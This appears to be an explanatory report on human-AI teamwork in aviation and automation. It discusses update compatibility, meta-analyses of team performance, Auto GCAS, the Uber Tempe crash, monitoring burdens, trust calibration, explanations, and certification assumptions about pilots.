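| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
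|---|---|
| Person alone | 850 |
| Machine A alone | 900 |
| Machine A, with the person taking over 150 cases | 977.5 |
| Machine B alone | 950 |
| Machine B, with the person taking over the same 150 cases | 935 |

Machine B alone would have to be right more than 97.75% of the time to beat the team with machine A. If the person kept the old habit, no improvement to B would make the new team better than the old one. Even if B never made a mistake, the person would still get 22.5 of the 150 cases wrong, and the team would score 977.5 again.

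The problem with B is that the person cannot predict its errors, but a more accurate machine's errors do not have to be unpredictable. If B's 50 errors all fell within a recognizable class of 75 cases, the person could take over only those, and the team would score 925 + (0.85 × 75) = 988.75.

The example is kind to the team with machine A, because it assumes that the person recognizes all 150 difficult cases and does as well on them as on any others. Cases that confuse a machine may confuse people too. If the person were right in only 60% of them, the team would score 940, and the airline should choose B. The person has to get at least two-thirds of them right to match B's 950. Recognition matters about as much. If the person notices only some of the difficult cases and leaves the rest to A, the score becomes:

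900 + (77.5 × share of the difficult cases noticed)

The person would then have to notice about 65% of them to match B.

The example also gives every error equal weight. In an aircraft, one bad decision near the ground can matter more than hundreds of poor choices of cruising altitude, so a machine that makes fewer errors could still be more dangerous.

The arithmetic shows that the team's score depends on who acts in which case, provided that a person can take over from the machine. If the person always follows the machine or cannot step in, the team's score is the same as the machine's.

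### Updates that break people's expectations

A software update can replace one machine with another overnight. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will need to return to the hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns that it is dependable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and keeps trusting its predictions for them.

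To test the idea, the researchers hired people online to play a game as factory inspectors. An AI called Marvin labeled each object as defective or not, and was right 80% of the time. Players could accept Marvin's answer, or have the correct answer computed, which earned them nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. A player who always accepted would earn, on average:

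(0.8 × 4) − (0.2 × 16) = 0 cents per object

Players could therefore make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. For instance, it might fail on blue squares, and a player who noticed this could accept its answers on everything else.

After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, and these players did better than before. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. These players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when Marvin would fail.

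This is direct evidence that a better machine can make a worse team, but the setting was artificial. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random so that nobody could become good at the task itself, and players could always buy a perfect answer. Results also settled as players got used to the new version. Players relearned fairly quickly because Marvin still made a mistake on about one object in seven and they found out immediately. A pilot might fly for years before encountering a new weakness in a reliable machine, and would have far fewer chances to learn from it.

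Bansal and his co-authors then checked whether ordinary training methods produce this kind of update. They trained programs on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and calculated a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. The programs, which predicted reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, all improved overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is an unusually large update, so these scores may exaggerate the problem. But the training included nothing to preserve what the old version did well.

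A high score does not guarantee a good result either. If machine B's errors are spread evenly, replacing A with B scores 0.95, but the team's result falls from 977.5 to 935. The drop comes entirely from new errors among the 850 cases that the person has stopped checking.

Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing errors during training on cases that the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that a small penalty made updates more compatible and barely reduced accuracy, but a large one reduced it noticeably. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some people. This approach would suit a doctor with a personal AI assistant better than an airline, where two pilots who may never have met share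 a cockpit and need the same version.

### Human-AI teams against the better partner alone

The inspector game compares a team before and after an update. Most experiments instead test whether people and AI do better together than alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each team with the person alone, and with whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

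They combined different kinds of scores using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. A positive g here means the team did better. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger analysis that covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one.

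| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments, from 74 papers | 420 papers |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better partner alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but the human-AI team did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Newer AI has not reversed this result.

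The average hides teams that did beat both partners. One experiment in the 2024 analysis gave people the same kind of help on different tasks, from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI teams on average outperformed either partner alone when the person was the stronger one (effect size +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. When the task was spotting fake reviews, for example, people could barely tell a fake from a real one, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

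Improving the machine usually improves the team. People's scores on the hotel reviews rose from 55% to 69% with the AI's help, and in both analyses people gained more from an AI that was better than they were. But the team doesn't get the full benefit, because people reject some good advice and accept some bad advice.

Once a machine is better than a person at a task like sorting hotel reviews, it is often right to leave the person out. But the average result of these experiments is weak evidence about an emergency in which the pilot knows something that the machine cannot detect. Nearly all of the experiments used tasks with clear answers that either partner could try to find alone, and the 2024 analysis excluded tasks that neither could do without the other.

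The experiments also mostly tested one way of working together. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but there was too little data to rule out chance. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams that divided the work did significantly better, both against people alone and against the better partner. This matters for the claim that teams depend on mutual prediction, because a person has fewer occasions to guess whether the machine is right when designers settle in advance who does what.

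Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference in the 2024 data, but in the 2026 data, people improved more when it did. Neither this finding nor the one about dividing the work proves cause and effect, because studies with these features may have differed in other ways too.

The 2026 analysis has its own weaknesses. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons between teams and people alone came from studies that also tested the AI by itself. Results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

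### Who recovers when something unexpected fails

The experiments leave out the situations in which pilots may be most valuable. Neogi and colleagues think people are the main source of recovery from hazards that designers did not anticipate. Their evidence includes the incident figures mentioned earlier, in which 55% of cases involved malfunctions and over 45% of those malfunctions had no procedure.

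The figures come from *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by a working group of industry and FAA specialists. It describes, for example, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that went out of control northwest of Perth in 2005. A software error had let the flight computers use data from a sensor already known to be faulty, and the manuals did not tell the crew what to do. In 2008, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power just before landing at Heathrow. The crew had no precedent, but they kept the aircraft under control, and it hit the ground with its wings level.

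The group reviewed only 20 major incidents, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The 55% is 11 incidents, and the 45% is about five of those 11. All 20 incidents involved the systems that control an aircraft's path, and investigators had published final reports on them by July 2009. The group warned that its figures do not show how often such events happen in practice.

The way the group chose the incidents also limits what we can learn from them about pilots. A "major incident" was an event that a formal board investigated but that did not qualify as an accident. If a crew failed to recover and the aircraft crashed, the case counted as an accident instead. Counting only the major incidents therefore overstates how well pilots recover.

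The group's other data weakly support the idea that crews usually cope with broken equipment. Observers recorded malfunctions on 20% of ordinary flights, and nearly all of those flights must have ended safely. Malfunctions were a factor in only 15% of the 26 accidents the group reviewed. But the data do not show how much was due to the pilots' skill rather than to backup systems and good checklists, and many of the malfunctions were probably minor.

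Pilots also contribute to accidents. Manual-flying errors were a factor in over 60% of the accidents reviewed. In over half of them, investigators found that the pilots were "out of the control loop", meaning they were not involved enough in flying to take over when they had to. These are familiar problems, so we cannot conclude from the data that unforeseen events make up much of the remaining risk. A machine that prevented ordinary handling errors might save more lives than one that improvised well.

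In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) studied 14 accidents in which crews prevented a worse outcome, including United 232 and Qantas 32. They chose these cases because the crews had succeeded. This is a reasonable way to learn how pilots recover, but it cannot show how often they do. They also compared similar emergencies that ended differently. On TransAsia Flight 235 in 2015, one engine lost thrust after takeoff from Taipei, and the crew shut down the working engine.

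Sarter and colleagues conclude that hidden software faults, unexpected kinds of failure and floods of alerts will probably continue to require human pilots. The accidents cannot confirm this judgment about future machines, because nobody has data on how a capable agent would have handled the same 14 emergencies. The safer conclusion is that pilots sometimes recover from failures that no procedure covers, so anyone who gives their work to a machine has to show that this ability will not be lost. People may also become worse at recovering from such failures. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the skills needed to oversee it.

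### What a machine's test results leave out

Machine B looks better than machine A if a manufacturer reports only the number of errors. But tests of the machine alone can also measure things relevant to the team. Engineers could test A and B without pilots and discover that A's errors cluster in crosswinds while B's do not. They could also calculate a compatibility score before releasing an update.

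They could not find out whether pilots notice the pattern, remember it under pressure or change their habits after the update. A machine can also change how people behave. In the drone-crew experiment, the students volunteered less information when their teammate was the synthetic pilot, and testing that program alone would not have revealed this.

The way a team shares information also affects its safety. Neogi and colleagues describe a simulation at Penn State of a drone delivery service with five electric vehicles making 60 flights in a day. One vehicle's battery was weakening and would eventually hold too little energy to complete a flight. The researchers varied what information each team member had and when members checked on each other. No arrangement detected the fault perfectly, and accuracy varied considerably between arrangements. More checking also meant more work, and busy members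 put off their checks until it was too late. The members were computer models, so the results do not predict how real operators would perform, but they show that reorganizing a team can change how safe it is without changing the machine.

### Auto GCAS: saving pilots without a conversation

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is one of the most successful safety systems in military aviation, and it works without any input from the pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control. The pilot can override it.

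The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The company helped develop it, but the individual cases are persuasive. In one, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed maneuver. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student woke in time to pull harder. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports three more saves in F-22s, including one in June 2020 after a pilot became disoriented over Alaska.

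The student would have died if the machine had explained its plan and waited for an answer. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which helped only if the pilot was conscious, understood the warning and flew the right maneuver. Auto GCAS made the pilot and aircraft safer together because it could do more by itself. This shows that a safe team does not always need dialogue, and it suggests that for some dangers designers should focus on improving the machine.

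It works so well partly because the problem is unusually clear in ways that choosing an airport for a sick passenger is not. A second or two before impact, the pilot and the machine have the same goal of avoiding the ground, so there are no plans to reconcile. One maneuver is nearly always right, and the machine can calculate how long it will remain possible.

Auto GCAS also reverses the roles in the example of the 1,000 decisions. The pilot is right almost all the time, and the machine takes over in the few cases in which the pilot has failed, so it has to recognize those cases very accurately. Suppose one flight in 100,000 would end in a crash, and the system activates needlessly on one flight in 1,000. Pilots would experience 100 needless activations for every life saved. They can switch the system off, and then it cannot save them.

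For this reason, the designers made avoiding a collision their third priority. The system first had to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, and then avoid interfering with the mission (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*).

To keep the system from interfering, the designers had to find out when pilots would consider an automatic pull-up unnecessary. Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, but this team measured time. Pilots flew toward terrain in different conditions and pulled up at the limit of what felt comfortable. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

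The team used the results to calculate a "nuisance budget". This is the time between the moment when pilots stop regarding a pull-up as a nuisance and the last moment when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground. For example, if pilots start to accept a pull-up 1.5 seconds before that last moment, the system has 1.5 seconds to act. If it acts earlier, pilots may switch it off, and if it acts later, the aircraft crashes.

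Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The lack of false alarms mattered most. The pilots also liked that it flew a maneuver they already knew from training, and that two arrows on their display moved toward each other as it got closer to activating. This was a small and unusually expert group, but their reasons match the properties Johnson and colleagues recommend for teammates. The pilots could see what the system was about to do, predict how it would do it, and stop it.

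Auto GCAS therefore still depends on the pilot and the machine being predictable to each other. The designers handled this in advance by measuring how pilots behave and building the results into the software. The system does not need information about a particular pilot's beliefs, because they make no difference in the last second or so before a crash.

The designers could not control how pilots would behave once they had the system. The design assumes that pilots will fly as they did without it, but a pilot who expects the system to help every time might take more risks. Lyons and his co-authors warn that pilots could even use the arrows, which the designers added to build trust, to judge how much closer to the ground they can fly.

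## Authority, responsibility and reliance

Auto GCAS flies an F-16 for a few seconds at a time, but an autonomous agent might fly an airliner for hours while a person remains accountable for the flight. That person has to keep track of what the machine is doing and decide when to rely on it.

### Who acts and who answers

*Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) defines authority as the requirement to carry out a task. Responsibility is accountability for the outcome, whether to an employer, a regulator or a court. An authority-responsibility mismatch exists when one party carries out a task and another is accountable for the outcome. David Woods first identified such mismatches in 1985.

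Automation tends to produce mismatches between authority and responsibility because people can hand only authority to the machine. Under US rules, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight no matter how much of it a computer flies, even if the pilot is on the ground. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026) quotes Pritchett as saying that people can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome.

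Someone responsible for work that another party performs has to check whether it is going as it should and step in if it isn't. This oversight takes information, attention and time, but a plan that lists only who performs each task doesn't account for it.

Neogi and colleagues give the example of an electric air taxi that is hard to control as it slows down and shifts its weight from wings to rotors. Engineers have proposed an automatic hover mode to handle this. The pilot no longer has to do the difficult flying, but may have to check the displays often to see whether the mode has engaged and is slowing the aircraft properly.

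Ijtsma and colleagues used a simulation to count the extra work created when one party performs a task and another is responsible for it. They simulated three airliners approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller. They sorted the tasks into eight groups, such as controlling speed or managing the route, and assigned each group to the flight crews or the controller. They combined five ways of assigning authority with five ways of assigning responsibility, for a total of 25 combinations. Whenever the party performing a task was not the one responsible for it, the software added a monitoring task for the responsible party.

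In one combination, the crews performed five of the eight groups but were responsible for only three. The controller performed the other three and was responsible for five, and so had to monitor the crews' work on two. In the most extreme case, the controller was responsible for all eight groups but only monitored while the crews performed them.

The total demand on each party depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority. Giving a task to a machine may therefore save a person little work if that person is still responsible for the task. The parties needed the most information from each other to do their own tasks when they shared authority about equally.

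The simulated crews and controller acted instantly and made no errors. Each monitoring task was a placeholder, so a quick glance counted as much as a careful check. The simulation therefore shows how often someone would need to monitor, but not how tiring the monitoring would be or how well a person would do it.

### Five delivery drones and one weak battery

Pritchett's group at Penn State later used the same software for the drone-delivery simulation in which one of five vehicles had a weakening battery. According to Neogi and colleagues, the day's 60 flights made up 30 cookie-delivery missions.

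The researchers also varied who had authority and responsibility, and the software again created monitoring tasks where the two did not match. They compared basic, full and extended monitoring. The NASA paper reports that monitoring added to the members' workload and to the information they had to exchange. It does not define the three forms or report how much each one added, so readers cannot judge whether extended monitoring was worth the extra effort.

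According to slides accompanying the paper by Neogi and colleagues, no form of monitoring was perfect because team members know different things, receive different information and check at different times. For example, a mechanic might know that a battery is aging but not how far the drone will fly next, while the operator knows the route but not the battery's history. A morning check could also pass a battery that will be too weak by the afternoon.

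The slides plot the chance of detecting the problem against the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a check catches 90% of flights that lack enough energy and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If two of the 60 flights lack energy, the team can expect:

correct alarms = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

false alarms = 0.1 × 58 = 5.8

About three alarms in four would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more weak batteries.

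Accuracy also depended on what the monitor compared the drone with. Checking whether the drone has enough energy for its mission can give a different result from checking whether the operation follows an idealized model of how it should run.

Busy team members put off monitoring because a missed check goes unnoticed when everything is going well, whereas a late delivery has immediate consequences. Crew resource management (CRM) counters this by explicitly requiring pilots to monitor. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need a similar rule.

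### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Uber employed a safety operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over if necessary.

The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

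Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency, because false alarms could make it brake hard for no reason. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while its system was driving. During that second, safety depended on the operator, but the car gave no warning until the second was over. The operator, who had been looking down, looked up about a second before the impact, too late to prevent it.

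The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticized Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, and for doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had put two people in each car until late 2017, then cut this to one. A second person might have seen Herzberg or told the operator to look up, although the second person's job had also included recording data.

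The software had authority over the steering and brakes, while the operator was responsible for the result. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had neglected her job, but Uber had designed it so that one person had to watch a mostly reliable car for hours and catch its rare mistakes within seconds.

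### Are people poor monitors by nature?

"Human operators are poor monitors," Pritchett said in her 2026 talk, citing a 1951 National Research Council report. Neogi and colleagues cite the report that Paul Fitts edited for the council that year, apparently the same one, for the narrower claim that people are poor *passive* monitors. This leaves open whether people can monitor well when they have something to do.

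Laboratory evidence supports the view that the problem lies in human attention. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour, although the display was simple and they had no other work.

Air traffic controllers are a counterexample, since they monitor aircraft for a living. They also give instructions, plan ahead and hear pilots respond, so they have reasons to keep their picture of the traffic up to date. The Penn State simulation also supports blaming the design. Its team members were computer models, which cannot get bored, yet they still missed checks when they had too much to do. Ijtsma and colleagues also argue that what looks like a human weakness can be built into the plan for an operation, whatever the operators' training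 or ability.

Both explanations are partly right, and they lead to similar advice. Pritchett wants to keep human pilots. Brinkmann, who covered her talk for Aerospace America, reports that Pritchett would like machines to tune the radios and run routine system checks while pilots stay engaged in the flying. Pritchett also wants machines to call for help when they reach their limits, which would spare people from watching them constantly.

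Better design can make monitoring more active, but it cannot give operators practice with rare failures. A pilot may go a whole career without seeing a fault that occurs once in a million flights. Having the machine call for help also has a limit, because it must first detect that something is wrong. In the Tempe crash, the software did not detect this until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents in their August 2026 position paper. An agent can produce plans, messages and actions faster than a person can read them. If it keeps asking for permission, the person may develop "approval fatigue" and start approving requests without examining them. The person's skills fade too. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, so careless approvals could affect how later systems behave.

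The paper recommends pauses at important decisions, shift rotations that relieve people before their attention fades, and practice to maintain their skills. Its evidence comes largely from office work, programming and general studies of automation, and it tests none of these remedies in a cockpit. But the decline in airline pilots' manual skills suggests that at least part of the argument applies to aviation. The paper argues against the way companies now build and use agents, but this does not imply that people can never oversee them well.

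### Trust and reliance

In 2004, the engineers John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, such as following the machine's advice or leaving it in control.

Trust in a machine and reliance on it often differ. A pilot who distrusts an autopilot may still use it because they have too much other work, while one who trusts it may still check it because the airline requires checks. Asking pilots how much they trust a machine therefore does not show whether they use it well.

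Over-reliance means following a machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Reliance is calibrated when people depend on the machine only where it is dependable, which makes both errors rare. More trust can reduce under-reliance while increasing over-reliance.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered questions. The teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases in which it could have helped, and wrong AI advice misled people in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started with the right answer. These percentages are based on different sets of questions, so they do not show that the first error was twice as common as the second.

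When one AI confirmed a person's wrong answer, the rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5% because teams trusted the AI that agreed with them. A pilot with two advisory systems could make the same mistake by trusting the one that supports the existing plan.

Under-reliance and over-reliance also differ in how much harm they can do. A pilot who rejects a good shortcut wastes some fuel, but one who accepts a bad route into a thunderstorm may lose the aircraft. An airline might reasonably accept more under-reliance on some decisions to prevent a few cases of dangerous over-reliance.

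### How air traffic controllers decide what to trust

Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed air traffic controllers at work in two British operations rooms and interviewed them. Their November paper, *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describes trust in colleagues, the institution and technology.

British air traffic controllers belong to "watches", groups that regularly work shifts together. They may leave more unsaid with a colleague whose style they know, and use shortcuts that move aircraft through faster and save fuel. They are more formal with a stranger or a newly qualified controller, and state their intentions explicitly. They trust that training has given the newcomer basic competence, then adjust as they learn more.

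Air traffic controllers learn from experience and from each other which unusual cases need checking when they use automated tools. When in doubt, they compare one tool with another, and they are trained never to rely on tools alone. Knowing how a tool works also helps. For example, one tool predicts conflicts between aircraft from the clearances that controllers have issued. A controller who knows this can guess that its predictions may be misleading if a pilot has misheard a clearance.

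This is calibrated reliance in everyday use. Besides a good display, controllers need time to learn a tool's weaknesses, colleagues who share what they have learned, and other information to compare with the tool's output. An agent that replaced half the controllers on a watch could remove some of the people who teach the others when to doubt the agent.

Procter and Rouncefield consider an agent that controls traffic while a person supervises, and one that recommends actions to a person who remains in control. They warn that supervision alone could erode controllers' skills. In the UK, controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified, so purely supervisory work would conflict with the present system. The short paper does not say how many controllers took part, and none of them was working with an autonomous agent. The paper is better evidence of how controllers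 rely on present tools than of how they would adapt to an agent.

### Does it help to show the machine's reasoning?

An explanation can correct a false belief, such as the Asiana crew's belief about the autothrottle. It might also help people decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice, but experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on how well this works.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested 125 people on difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves, much as a pilot may be unable to redo a computer's calculation. Each saw eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation. The share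 of wrong answers they accepted follows from the published results:

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

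Palod and colleagues conclude that an AI's reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their results only partly support this. Seeing the full reasoning made people much more likely to accept correct answers and only slightly more likely to accept wrong ones. Overall, it improved the accuracy of their judgments as much as seeing arguments for and against the answer did.

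The paper also says that reasoning and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%. It ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups.

Presenting both sides still has an advantage when accepting bad advice is the more serious error, because the group shown both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

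Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect depends on the task. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing part of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time:

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, out of 5 |
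|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but the explanation increased their confidence without improving their accuracy. This is a problem for a pilot, who may be less willing to reconsider a decision after hearing a convincing reason for it.

People scored much higher on written logic questions from the US law-school entrance test when an AI explained its answers. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time, and gave each form of help to 20 people. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, below the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone. They accepted 89.2% of its correct answers but replaced only 47.5% of its wrong answers with the right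 one.

A reader can probably check a written argument against a written question more easily than against a pattern of shapes. But the experiments also used different AI models, so the task may not explain the whole difference. Pilots would have less time than either group, and an explanation they cannot check before they have to act may only make them more confident.

Showing the AI's confidence was no more dependable. In a second puzzle experiment with 100 people, those who saw the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer corrected 37.5% of its errors, while those who saw its written explanations corrected 16.2%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities scored 47.0%, about the same as those who saw only the AI's answer.

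Cohen and colleagues also used the probabilities to decide whose answer to accept. Their rule took the AI's answer if its first choice was sufficiently more probable than its second, and otherwise kept the person's. This would have raised the score on the puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%. They calculated this from answers people had already given, so the rule needs testing in a new trial. Still, the result suggests that a machine's confidence may be more useful for dividing decisions between person and machine than as another number for a busy person to interpret.

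*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations had little effect on people's reported confidence or their reliance on the AI. About 200 participants saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Their average confidence was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively, and reported reliance did not differ significantly. Participants were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain. These self-reports cannot show whether people followed the right advice, but they give no sign that an explanation alone makes people more cautious or more trusting.

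### One person and several aircraft

Companies that want to fly without a pilot on board often plan to have one person on the ground oversee several aircraft. In *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, Ryan (2026) reported in July that Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary developing pilotless air taxis, had completed a simulated test of this arrangement with NASA.

The simulated aircraft flew fixed instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, near San Francisco, among conventional traffic. A supervisor in Wisk's laboratory oversaw three aircraft at once and spoke directly to air traffic controllers in a NASA simulator, who used their existing procedures. The tests included both routine flights and flights with problems. The researchers measured reply times, task delays, and supervisors' situational awareness and workload.

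Ryan gives no results for these measures. Wisk and NASA said only that the results would support further work on communications, procedures and human oversight. The exercise shows they could connect supervisors, controllers and simulated aircraft under existing procedures. Without the results, nobody outside the project can tell whether three aircraft were easy to supervise or too many. The most useful figure would be how long the other two aircraft waited while the supervisor dealt with an emergency on the third.

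The number of machines matters less than how often they need attention and whether they need it at the same time. Suppose each aircraft needs the supervisor 10% of the time, at random. The chance that at least two of three aircraft need help at a given moment is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

With ten aircraft, the chance rises to about 26%. An aircraft that needs help only 1% of the time would be much easier to add to the group, so better autonomy can let one person supervise more machines.

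Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes research by the computer scientist Julie Adams on robots that move on the ground and in the air. A swarm can often finish its job after losing a few robots, so its supervisor can sometimes ignore one in trouble, whereas someone supervising three air taxis with passengers cannot ignore any of them.

The calculation also assumes that the aircraft run into trouble independently. A thunderstorm, a lost data link or a fault in software they all use could affect every aircraft at once. They would then all need the supervisor's attention at the same time, and an average workload measured over an ordinary day would not show this.

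### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have tried to avoid constant supervision by having cars request help. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, says its cars send queries to remote staff in unusual situations, such as a confusing road closure. Staff can answer or suggest a path, but the car keeps driving itself and can reject the suggestion. Unlike Uber's operator in Tempe, staff therefore do not have to watch normal journeys in case something goes wrong.

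This is close to what Pritchett wants from aircraft. It works only if the car detects that it needs help, someone is free to answer, and the car can wait safely. A remote assistant could not have prevented the Tempe crash by answering questions, because the software did not register a problem until almost the moment of impact.

Problems that affect many vehicles at once are as difficult for robotaxis as for aircraft. Suppose that traffic lights fail across a district and 50 cars request help at the same time. If five assistants each need 30 seconds per car, the last five cars wait four and a half minutes before anyone starts on their requests. A car can usually stop while it waits, although it may block a junction or a fire engine. An air taxi has to keep flying or hover, and both drain its battery. A company that copies the robotaxi arrangement for aircraft would therefore need enough staff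 for the busiest few minutes, or aircraft that can land safely without help.

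## What certification rules assume about the human

Regulators will decide whether an air taxi may fly with its only supervisor on the ground, but they wrote most of their existing rules for aircraft with pilots on board. For large aircraft, two sections, numbered the same in US and European rules, do most to define the crew's role. Section 25.1309 covers equipment failures, and section 25.1302 covers how the crew use equipment, including when it works as designed.

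### Section 25.1309: counting on the pilot

Under section 25.1309, the more harm a failure could do, the less likely the manufacturer must make it. Engineers sort failures by severity, partly according to what they do to the crew:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | The crew have significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | The crew may be too busy or distressed to perform reliably | 1 in 10 million |
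| Catastrophic | Many people die, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. The aircraft must also tell the crew about unsafe conditions in time for them to act.

The manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly, provided that the response does not take exceptional skill or strength or disrupt their other safety tasks. This assumption can carry a great deal of weight. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the crew respond correctly. If crews fail to do so one time in 100, the chance of losing the aircraft in any hour is:

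1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

That is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet the limit, crews would have to respond wrongly no more than once in 10,000 times. But engineers do not normally estimate this rate, because regulators consider the probability of crew error impossible to predict. Once regulators accept that pilots can cope, the calculation treats the correct response as certain.

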